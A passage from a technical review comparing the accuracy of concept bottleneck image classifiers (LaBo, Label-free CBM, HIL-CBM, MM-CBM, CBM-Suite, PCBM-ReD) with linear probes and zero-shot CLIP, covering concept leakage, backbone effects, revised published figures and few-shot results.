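Two hidden units with opposite weights can therefore pass a coordinate through unchanged. With enough hidden units and enough concepts, this architecture could copy any linear probe, as a linear bottleneck can.

The 25-point drop shows that training didn't find such a solution. This makes sense, since the concept layer is trained only to predict the image–text model's scores, not to preserve information about the classes. But plenty of class information evidently still gets through. The ReLU model was 82.3% accurate with relevant concepts, so the drop leaves it about 57% accurate with meaningless ones, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

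Schmalwasser and colleagues' construction leads to a similar conclusion. It still works if each random score passes through an invertible function such as tanh, because a classifier can undo the function and recover the embedding. The scores still contain the information, but it is harder for a linear final layer to use because the layer can't undo tanh exactly.

Training the final layer to imitate a linear probe may encourage it to use this hidden information, because the probe does not use concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way need further tests for leakage. The original CBMs already had non-linear concept layers, since they used deep networks to predict concepts, and Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage in bottlenecks with joint or sequential training.

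The ReLU makes accuracy more sensitive to the concept list, which helps detect a bad list. High accuracy is weaker evidence that a list is good, because the predictions could still depend partly on leakage. Rounding every concept score to yes or no would limit leakage more, since tigers and zebras would then get the same answer for "striped fur". But with hundreds of concepts, the pattern of answers could still identify the class, even if the concept names were meaningless.

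## Accuracy against black-box baselines with full training data

A fair measure of the accuracy lost to a bottleneck is the gap between it and a linear probe, or the original network, on the same backbone. With full training data, this gap is usually between 0.5 and 5 percentage points. Published accuracies for the same dataset can differ by more than 20 points, mostly because the backbones differ.

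### Why raw accuracies mislead

On CIFAR-100, Label-free CBM has a published accuracy of 65.13% with CLIP's ResNet-50 as its backbone, and LaBo has 86.82% with the much stronger ViT-L/14. Tapli and colleagues list the two figures side by side, but the difference in backbones favors LaBo.

Two other published results help explain the 21.7-point difference. Yang and colleagues also ran LaBo on CLIP's ResNet-50, and Oikarinen and colleagues trained a version of Label-free CBM with a dense final layer, like LaBo's.

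| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free CBM, from a sparse to a dense final layer | 65.1% | 67.9% | +2.8 |
| From dense Label-free CBM to LaBo, both on ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| LaBo, from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14 | 69.1% | 86.8% | +17.7 |

The backbone accounts for about four fifths of the difference between LaBo and Label-free CBM. All other differences between the two designs together account for about a percentage point, even though LaBo uses about 5,000 concepts here and Label-free CBM uses 824.

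Label-free CBM can even score higher than LaBo. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, 2026) reports CIFAR-100 accuracies of 68.8% for Label-free CBM and 68.1% for LaBo, both with convolutional backbones. These figures come from the paper that introduced PS-CBM, another recent bottleneck model.

Tapli and colleagues also rank their own method, CBM-Suite, first on CIFAR-100 with 92.5%, but it uses yet another backbone, the newer Perception Encoder. On the bird dataset they report 86.7%, and they name the backbone as a ResNet-18 in the main text but as the Perception Encoder in the supplement. The supplement is probably right, because 86.7% is ten points above the best figure that Oikarinen and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset.

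### The gap on a shared backbone

A fair comparison should include three newer designs. HIL-CBM, a hierarchical model by Xie and colleagues, predicts a parent category as well as a class. SALF-CBM extends Label-free CBM by also locating each concept in the image. MM-CBM, by Shi and colleagues, computes the concept weights for each class from the class's name.

Each baseline in the table is either a linear probe or the original network on the same backbone. The last column shows how many more mistakes the bottleneck makes than its baseline. MM-CBM adds up only the five largest concept contributions to each class score, instead of using a sparse weight matrix. CBM-Suite trains its final layer with an elastic net penalty, but its optimiser, Adam, usually doesn't shrink weights to exactly zero.

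| Design | Final layer | Backbone | Dataset | Bottleneck | Baseline | Gap | Extra errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc CBM, labelled concepts | Sparse | CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 70.1% | −18.1 | 61% |
| Post-hoc CBM, text concepts | Sparse | CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 60.0% | 70.1% | −10.1 | 34% |
| Post-hoc CBM, labelled concepts | Sparse | ResNet-18 | Birds | 58.8% | 61.2% | −2.4 | 6% |
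| Label-free CBM | Sparse | CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 70.1% | −5.0 | 17% |
| Label-free CBM | Sparse | ResNet-18 | Birds | 74.3% | 76.7% | −2.4 | 10% |
| Label-free CBM | Sparse | ResNet-50 | Places365 | 43.7% | 48.6% | −4.9 | 9% |
| Label-free CBM | Sparse | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 72.0% | 76.1% | −4.2 | 18% |
| LaBo | Dense | CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 69.1% | 70.1% | −1.0 | 3% |
| LaBo | Dense | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Birds | 71.8% | 75.5% | −3.7 | 15% |
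| LaBo | Dense | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Average of 11 | 85.7% | 87.4% | −1.7 | 13% |
| HIL-CBM | Sparse | CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 70.1% | −0.6 | 2% |
| HIL-CBM | Sparse | ResNet-18 | Birds | 75.4% | 76.7% | −1.4 | 6% |
| HIL-CBM | Sparse | ResNet-50 | Places365 | 47.6% | 48.6% | −1.0 | 2% |
| HIL-CBM | Sparse | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.5% | 76.1% | −0.6 | 2% |
| SALF-CBM | Sparse | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 76.1% | −0.8 | 3% |
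| SALF-CBM | Dense | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.3% | 76.1% | +0.1 | −1% |
| MM-CBM | Five concepts per class score | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-100 | 84.1% | 87.5% | −3.4 | 27% |
| MM-CBM | Five concepts per class score | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Birds | 75.0% | 84.5% | −9.5 | 61% |
| MM-CBM | Five concepts per class score | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 81.9% | 83.9% | −2.0 | 12% |
| CBM-Suite, best pair | Penalised | Perception Encoder | ImageNet100 | 96.1% | 96.6% | −0.4 | 12% |

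The gap in percentage points can understate the loss when the baseline is already very accurate. On CIFAR-10, MM-CBM scores 97.5% against its probe's 98.0%, which is only half a point lower but means 25% more errors. Label-free CBM has a 4.2-point gap on ImageNet, but a smaller relative increase in errors. *AnyBottle* notes a related problem with one of the methods it tests, whose backbone was trained with ImageNet labels. On datasets made from ImageNet images, the black-box reference for this backbone is close to perfect, so the gap is bound to be small.

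LaBo's accuracy is on average 1.7 points below the probe's, a small gap for a model that predicts only from phrases. Yang and colleagues also report that LaBo beats the probe by 1.5 points on average, but that figure includes five settings with only a few images per class. Some of the 1.7-point gap may arise because the probe uses features from before CLIP's last projection. For ViT-L/14, these features have 1,024 dimensions, while LaBo's concept scores depend on only 768.

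On the bird images, Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with CompDL, which trains a linear layer on CLIP's scores for human-designed class descriptions. CompDL reached 52.6% accuracy, nearly 23 points below the probe, while LaBo was 3.7 points below. LaBo uses far more concepts for the birds than people are likely to write by hand, so the difference may come from the number of concepts as much as from their quality.

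The gap between MM-CBM and the probe varies a lot between datasets. It is widest on the birds and on a collection of textures, where MM-CBM reached 75.6% and the probe 82.1%. Telling the classes apart in both datasets takes fine detail, and five concepts may not be enough for that.

SALF-CBM's dense version slightly outperforms the original network on ImageNet and beats it by 0.8 points on Places365. A linear bottleneck can represent only what a linear probe on the same features can, so such a lead must come from the training or from extra features. SALF-CBM scores concepts at separate locations in the image, which may preserve details that the original network averages away before its last layer.

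### Where HIL-CBM's gains come from

HIL-CBM has the smallest accuracy gaps to the black-box baselines of the sparse designs in the table. Xie and colleagues attribute this to its hierarchy, but their tests suggest that much of the improvement has other causes.

A version of the two-level model was trained without the two losses that tie the levels together and without the final stage of joint training. It predicts classes in nearly the same way as Label-free CBM, with the same backbone and concept list. On CIFAR-100, this version reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with the 65.1% published for Label-free CBM. The full model reached 69.5%, so most of its lead doesn't depend on linking the two levels. Cagliyan also lists 68.8% for Label-free CBM, so the original figure may be low for this method, or the later models may have less sparse final layers.

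On ImageNet, the stripped-down version reached 72.0%, about the same as Label-free CBM. Joint training with the loss that keeps class and parent category consistent raised accuracy to 74.9%, and adding the other loss brought it to 75.5%. But joint training also drops the elastic net penalty and adjusts only the nonzero weights. Because the penalty shrinks the weights it leaves nonzero, removing it at this stage could improve accuracy even without a hierarchy.

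The larger number of concepts is unlikely to explain HIL-CBM's gain. Label-free CBM's ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.14 points when Xie and colleagues gave it as many concepts as HIL-CBM has in total. Refitting Label-free CBM's non-zero weights without the penalty would show how much the hierarchy itself contributes.

### Probes vary too

The accuracy gap between a bottleneck model and its black-box baseline also depends on how accurate the baseline is. Semenov and colleagues report 80.0% for a linear probe on CIFAR-100 and 79.3% on the bird dataset. Shi and colleagues report 87.5% and 84.5% on the same two datasets with CLIP's ViT-L/14, the backbone that Semenov and colleagues mainly use. Both groups report 83.9% on ImageNet.

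This affects one of the few cases where a bottleneck seems to beat its probe. The bird model by Semenov and colleagues reached 80.0%, which is 0.7 points above their own probe but 4.5 points below the probe that Shi and colleagues report. The two papers may have prepared or split the images differently, so the second comparison isn't exact either. Still, a lead of less than a point over a single probe is weak evidence that a bottleneck is better than a linear classifier.

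### Figures that change between papers

Oikarinen and colleagues give post-hoc CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 43.2%, the figure in the first version of the post-hoc CBM paper. Yuksekgonul and colleagues later changed most of their results, and the current version gives 52.0%.

| Dataset and concepts | First version | Current version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, labelled concepts | 70.5% | 77.7% |
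| CIFAR-10, text concepts | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100, labelled concepts | 43.2% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100, text concepts | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Birds, labelled concepts | 59.6% | 58.8% |

Both versions use the same backbones, with the same baseline accuracies, and the same number of concepts for each CIFAR dataset. The change therefore most likely comes from how Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the final layer. In the first version they trained it for ten epochs with Adam, while in the current version they used a different solver and a penalty tuned on validation data. For the bird dataset, they also reduced the number of concepts from 312 to 112. If training explains the 8.8-point rise on CIFAR-100, it can affect accuracy more than the choice between many of these designs.

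The old figures for post-hoc CBM make later methods look better by comparison on CIFAR-100. Label-free CBM leads post-hoc CBM with text concepts by 9.1 points with the old figure and 5.1 with the current one. LaBo's lead falls from 13.1 points to 9.1. Xie and colleagues still quoted the old results in April 2026, while Cagliyan uses the current ones.

The discrepancy is bigger on the bird dataset, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% accuracy for the original network and Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7%. Both teams say they used a ResNet-18 trained on the birds, from the same public collection. Oikarinen and colleagues say they chose it to match the earlier paper, and they seem to have measured its accuracy themselves. Neither paper explains the difference. It may come from how each team cropped and rescaled the photographs, since a network usually does worse on images prepared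 differently from its training images.

On the bird dataset, Label-free CBM reaches 74.3% accuracy and post-hoc CBM reaches 58.8%, but each is 2.4 points below its own black-box baseline. The difference between the baselines, whatever its cause, therefore accounts for all of Label-free CBM's apparent advantage.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that their bottleneck matches the original model on the SIIM-ISIC skin lesions, although its AUROC is clearly lower. A change of metric explains the mismatch. The claim fits the first version of the paper, which reported accuracy instead, with 82.8% for the bottleneck and 83.0% for the original model. But accuracy could hardly have revealed a difference, because 400 of the 500 test images show benign lesions and a model that always answers "benign" would be right 80% of the time.

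### Four backbones and four scorers

Tapli and colleagues tested the effect of the backbone directly by training a CBM-Suite bottleneck on ImageNet100 for each pairing of four backbones with four image–text models. The image–text model supplies the concept scores that the bottleneck learns to imitate. Among the backbones, DINOv2 and Franca learned from images without labels or captions, while the ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet's labels.

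| Backbone | Linear probe | CLIP scores | SigLIP scores | FLAIR scores | SAIL scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 89.16% | 90.12% | 87.00% | 85.56% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 91.74% | 89.68% | 89.28% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.66% | 93.68% | 90.08% | 88.40% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 95.84% | 96.14% | 93.84% | 93.56% |

The backbone affects accuracy more than the scorer does. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the Perception Encoder adds 6 to 8 points, depending on the scorer. With the backbone fixed, the best and worst scorers differ by 2.6 to 5.3 points.

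The scorer affects the gap between the bottleneck and the linear probe more than the backbone does. Averaged over the four backbones, the gap is 0.8 points with SigLIP, 1.0 with CLIP, 3.5 with FLAIR and 4.5 with SAIL. Averaged over the four scorers, it ranges from 1.7 points with the Perception Encoder to 3.3 with the ResNet-50. A stronger backbone raises the bottleneck's accuracy mainly because it also raises the probe's.

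On ImageNet100, CBM-Suite's best pair, the Perception Encoder with SigLIP, is 0.42 points below its probe. This is 21 images out of 5,000 if the test set is the usual 50 validation images per class. However, ImageNet100 is much easier than the full ImageNet, where CBM-Suite reached 81.6% with the Perception Encoder and CLIP, compared with LaBo's 84.0% with the older ViT-L/14.

### Learning from the linear probe

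CBM-Suite narrows the gap with distillation, in which the final layer also learns to imitate a linear probe, its teacher. Let p_T be the probe's class probabilities and q_T the bottleneck's, both computed after dividing the class scores by a temperature T. The final layer then minimises

α (cross-entropy + elastic net penalty) + β T² KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α and β set the balance. (The printed formula leaves out the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, but the method needs it.)

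Suppose the probe gives a photograph scores of 4 for tiger, 2 for lion and 0 for horse. With T = 1, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. With T = 2, the value used for ImageNet100, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. These softened probabilities give the final layer more information to learn from than the class label "tiger" alone, because they also show that the photograph looks more like a lion than a horse.

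Tapli and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 backbone and SAIL's scores.

| Dataset | Without distillation | With distillation | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

Distillation closes about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. Some of the improvement may come from weaker regularization rather than the teacher's extra information. The distillation term makes the rest of the loss larger while the elastic net penalty keeps the same weight, so the penalty constrains the final layer less and the distilled model may be less sparse.

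Using SigLIP instead of SAIL as the scorer would have helped more, as the same backbone then reached 90.12% on ImageNet100. On Places365, the result is poor even after distillation, with a gap of 11.9 points. Label-free CBM, which has a linear concept layer and learns from CLIP, has a gap of only 4.9 points there, also with a ResNet-50. CBM-Suite's ReLU, which also lowered accuracy on ImageNet100, may explain part of the difference.

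### The most accurate bottlenecks of 2026

The highest accuracies among these designs come from newer or larger backbones.

| Dataset | Best accuracy | Design | Backbone | Probe on the same backbone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.7% | MM-CBM | EVA-CLIP | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 85.7% | MM-CBM | SigLIP2 | 87.1% |
| Birds | 86.7% | CBM-Suite | Probably Perception Encoder | – |
| Places365 | 55.0% | HIL-CBM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | – |

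On CIFAR-100, MM-CBM trails its probe by 3.4 points with CLIP's ViT-L/14 but by only 0.3 with EVA-CLIP. On ImageNet, the gap falls from 2.0 points to 1.4 with SigLIP2. Better backbones therefore seem to reduce the accuracy lost to the bottleneck as well as raise the model's overall accuracy, though on CIFAR-100 a probe with 93% accuracy also leaves less room for a gap.

A stronger general-purpose backbone helps HIL-CBM more on some datasets than on others. When Xie and colleagues replaced its ResNets with CLIP's ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 75.5% to 79.4% on ImageNet. It stayed at about 75.3% on the bird dataset, presumably because the much smaller ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise those species.

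## Accuracy with only a few training images per class

When labelled images are scarce, a bottleneck can be more accurate than a linear probe. With one training image per class, LaBo beat the probe by 11.7 points on average over 11 datasets. But the probe has to learn each class from one image, and CLIP is more accurate than both with no training images, by comparing each image with the class names.

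### LaBo against a linear probe

Yang and colleagues trained both classifiers on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 random images per class, and on the full training sets, with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the backbone. The datasets cover everyday objects, food, aircraft, flowers, birds, human actions, textures, skin lesions and satellite images.

| Images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | LaBo's lead | Datasets where LaBo leads |
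| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.69% | 63.35% | +11.66 | 10 of 11 |
| 2 | 65.13% | 68.10% | +2.97 | 8 |
| 4 | 72.33% | 72.08% | −0.25 | 6 |
| 8 | 77.38% | 76.19% | −1.19 | 2 |
| 16 | 81.53% | 79.11% | −2.42 | 0 |
| All | 87.38% | 85.72% | −1.66 | 1 |

The probe catches up with LaBo by four images per class. LaBo's published average lead of 1.5 points weights all six rows equally and depends on the first row. Without that row, the probe leads by an average of half a point.

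The one-image lead also varies widely between datasets. Nearly three quarters of it comes from four datasets: CIFAR-10 (28.6 points), CIFAR-100 (23.5), food (22.7) and human actions (18.2). The lead averages about five points on the other seven. Most classes in the first four are everyday things that GPT-3 can describe and that probably appear in many of CLIP's training captions.

On the flowers, the probe beats LaBo at every training size, scoring 88.1% against 82.1% with one image per class. Yang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3, whose text about flowers is largely non-visual. The probe's own accuracy must also be part of the reason, since 88% from one image per class leaves little for any text to add. On the satellite images, LaBo leads with one image per class but trails by 5.1 points with four.

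The skin-lesion results are too erratic to interpret. The probe's accuracy falls from 55.3% with two images per class to 44.5% with four, presumably because of the particular images drawn. About two thirds of the photographs in this collection show ordinary moles, so always answering "mole" would be more accurate than either classifier in every few-shot test.

### Why text helps most with one image

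A probe for the 200 bird species has to learn a separate vector for each species. If its only photograph of a gull shows the bird on a beach, the probe can't separate the gull's features from the sand's. LaBo builds its class vectors from the text vectors of GPT-3's phrases, which don't depend on that photograph, and each class starts with higher weights on the phrases written for it.

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo's language-based starting weights by replacing them with random ones. The language-based weights mattered more with few training images, which provide less evidence about which concepts are important. The test removed only part of LaBo's use of language, because the concepts were still GPT-3's phrases and LaBo still selected them class by class.

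LaBo's lead over the probe with one training image per class also depends on applying a softmax to its weights. Without the softmax, LaBo's average accuracy is only a point higher than the probe's, possibly because unrestricted weights quickly move away from their starting values to fit the few training images.

LaBo also needs several phrases per class. With one training image per class, it is ten points behind the probe when it uses one phrase per class and about level when it uses five. The choice of phrases matters too. CompDL, a bottleneck with human-designed descriptions, reached only 13.6% accuracy on bird classification with one training image per species, compared with 28.4% for a probe and 35.1% for LaBo. All three used CLIP ViT-B/32. With five images per species, CompDL reached 33.2%, while LaBo and the probe were almost level at 55.7% and 55.4%.

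With more images, the probe can average out incidental details of single photographs, such as a beach. It can then use any direction in the embedding, including features that CLIP's last projection removes before LaBo computes its scores. LaBo's class vectors are still averages of text vectors, so misleading photographs affect them less, but they also improve more slowly with good ones. The gap between the probe and LaBo is 2.4 points at 16 images per class, which is larger than with the full training sets.

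### CLIP with no training images

*Concepts from Representations* reports that zero-shot CLIP, which picks the class name most similar to the image, has an average accuracy of 69.69% on the same 11 datasets. That is 6.3 points higher than LaBo trained on one image per class and 1.6 points higher than LaBo trained on two.

The two sets of results are closely comparable. *Concepts from Representations* uses LaBo's data splits, and both papers measure ImageNet accuracy on the development images. Both use a ViT-L/14 backbone, although one paper loaded it from OpenAI's release and the other from OpenCLIP, which offers several trained versions. The prompts can't match because LaBo has no class prompts.

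| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Probe, 1 image | LaBo, 1 image | Probe, 16 images | LaBo, 16 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 72.9% | 42.3% | 51.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 62.4% | 91.1% | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 39.3% | 62.7% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Food | 90.9% | 57.8% | 80.4% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| Aircraft | 31.8% | 28.3% | 32.7% | 56.4% | 55.0% |
| Flowers | 79.5% | 88.1% | 82.1% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
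| Birds | 62.2% | 47.7% | 54.2% | 83.7% | 80.7% |
| Human actions | 75.3% | 60.6% | 78.8% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Textures | 57.1% | 41.7% | 53.6% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| Skin lesions | 58.2% | 33.1% | 36.6% | 61.7% | 55.7% |
| Satellite images | 64.9% | 67.6% | 73.7% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| Average | 69.7% | 51.7% | 63.4% | 81.5% | 79.1% |

With four training images per class, LaBo is more accurate on average than zero-shot CLIP, but even with 16 it is less accurate on five datasets. One of these is ImageNet, where 16 images per class means 16,000 labelled images in total. The linear probe with 16 images per class is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP only on the food dataset.

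LaBo leaves class names out of its concepts to keep its explanations informative, but it still needs the names to prompt GPT-3. Its lead over the linear probe therefore shows that using some language is better than using none, but not that descriptions are better than names. The zero-shot results suggest that names are better.

Descriptions help when they are added to class names. CuPL, a zero-shot method that uses class descriptions from a language model, averages 71.65% on these datasets, within half a point of LaBo with four labelled images per class. Yang and colleagues' tests with human-written text on ImageNet are consistent with this. GPT-3's phrases did best with one image per class, but WordNet definitions, which lie closer to the class names in CLIP's embedding space, were more accurate with 2 to 16 images per class (64.1% against 62.9% with four).

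LaBo's one-image setting also uses far more than one labelled image per class. Yang and colleagues used the full development set to choose the learning rate, the batch size, the selection weights and which training checkpoint to keep. For the food dataset, that set has 200 labelled photographs per class. The probe used the same images, but only to set the strength of its penalty. On ImageNet, both models were also scored on the development images.

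Tuning of this kind can greatly improve accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, tested a few-shot method called GDA with two images per class. Choosing one of its settings with held-out labels instead of using the default raised accuracy from 57.8% to 70.2%. How much LaBo gained from its tuning is unknown, but zero-shot CLIP had no labels to tune on.

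### Probes that start from the class names

A fairer black-box baseline is a linear probe that also uses the class names. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, give a simple account of how much a name is worth. Suppose a class has n training images with average embedding x̄, and its name has the text vector t. If images and names both scatter evenly around the true centre of the class, the best estimate of that centre is

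m = (n x̄ + κ t) / (n + κ), with κ = σ² / τ²

where σ² measures how widely the images of a class scatter and τ² how far a name tends to lie from its class. The name then counts as κ extra images. (The method first subtracts the average image vector from the images and the average text vector from the names, so that CLIP's separation of the two doesn't count as an error in the names.)

On validation data, the best κ for CLIP was about 4 for both ViT-L/14 and the smaller ViT-B/16. The class name therefore gets 80% of the weight with one training image per class, 50% with four, and 20% with 16. Measured in training images, LaBo's descriptions are worth about one per class, since LaBo with one image per class is slightly less accurate than a plain probe with two.

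Several probes use class names in roughly this way. LP++ gives class c the vector w_c + α_c t_c, where t_c is the text vector of the class name. It learns both the image-based part w_c and the weight α_c. CLAP penalises the distance between each class vector and the text vector of its name. TASP, the probe from Bensaid and colleagues, has a similar penalty and also treats each name as a weighted training example.

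| Experiment | Classifier | Zero-shot CLIP | 1 image | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaBo's 11 datasets, ViT-L/14 | Plain probe | 69.7% | 51.7% | 65.1% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| | LaBo | 69.7% | 63.4% | 68.1% | 72.1% | 76.2% | 79.1% |
| A different set of 11, ViT-B/16 | Plain probe | 65.3% | 45.8% | 58.0% | 68.0% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| | TASP | 65.3% | 71.1% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
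| Nine datasets, five backbones | LP++ | 64.8% | 66.6% | 70.3% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| | CLAP | 64.8% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

Accuracies from different experiments aren't comparable, but the gaps between methods within each experiment are informative. TASP beats the plain probe by 25 points with one image per class and by 2.6 points with 16, whereas LaBo's lead disappears by four images. Some of TASP's lead may come from training on ten altered copies of each image. Li and colleagues ran LP++ and CLAP without altered copies or validation labels, and both beat zero-shot CLIP on average at every training-set size.

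However, using class names doesn't guarantee that the first training image per class will improve accuracy. Bensaid and colleagues found that, with features from the large Perception Encoder and one image per class, LP++ reached 83.0%, slightly less than the 83.8% from class names alone, while TASP reached 87.1%.

LaBo and TASP can be compared more directly on six of LaBo's datasets, covering ImageNet, food, aircraft, flowers, textures and human actions, because both papers used the same test images for them. With one training image per class, a version of TASP averages 69.9% on these six and LaBo averages 63.1%. LaBo leads only on human actions. This version of TASP combines the weaker CLIP ViT-B/16 with features from DINOv3. Adding DINOv3 raised TASP's one-image accuracy by 3.7 points across all 11 of its datasets, so it may account for about half of the lead. LaBo is unlikely to keep any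 advantage over a probe that uses class names, given the rest of the lead and the zero-shot results.

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with one method that uses class names, CoOp, which learns the wording of the prompt around each name. On five datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32, LaBo and CoOp both averaged 70.1% accuracy, and the plain probe averaged 72.2%. But they ran this test with 16 images per class, when class names matter least.

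### PCBM-ReD and other recent bottlenecks

PCBM-ReD, the method from *Concepts from Representations*, uses the class names to set its starting weights but leaves them out of the concept list. Before any training, its average accuracy is 69.73%, almost exactly the same as zero-shot CLIP's, and the two differ by no more than 0.3 points on any dataset. With CuPL's descriptions, it averages 71.68%.

This almost exact match is weak evidence about the concepts, because an embedding rebuilt from hundreds of concept vectors stays close to the original. It does show that a bottleneck can keep the benefit of class names, which LaBo loses.

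With 1 to 16 labelled images per class, PCBM-ReD beats LaBo by 5.01 points on average. If that figure weights the five training sizes equally, PCBM-ReD averages about 76.8%, LaBo 71.8% and the plain probe 69.6%. Part of the lead may come from extra data, because PCBM-ReD finds and selects its concepts using all the training images without their labels. In the one-image test on birds, it has 200 labelled photographs and nearly 3,800 unlabelled ones. That suits users who have many unlabelled photographs, but someone with only 200 photographs in total couldn't expect the same accuracy.

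With full training data and ViT-L/14, PCBM-ReD averages 86.97% on the 11 datasets, 0.4 points below the probe and 1.3 above LaBo. Shang and colleagues' incremental residual model averages 83.39%. PCBM-ReD slightly outperforms the probe on ImageNet and the bird dataset, and falls furthest behind it on skin lesions (81.4% against 83.2%) and satellite images (93.3% against 95.0%).

A second full-data comparison uses CLIP's ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset. PCBM-ReD averages 76.9% accuracy, the probe 77.0% and VLG-CBM 73.7%. PCBM-ReD's lead over VLG-CBM is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because the VLG-CBM figures match that method's averages for models limited to between 5 and 30 concepts per class.

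*V2C-CBM* (2025), another label-free bottleneck, also uses LaBo as its few-shot baseline. With full training data, it averages 85.7% on the ten datasets it shares with LaBo, compared with LaBo's 85.3%. With only one image per class, LaBo is a weak baseline, since a new bottleneck could beat it by six points on this benchmark and still be less accurate than zero-shot CLIP.
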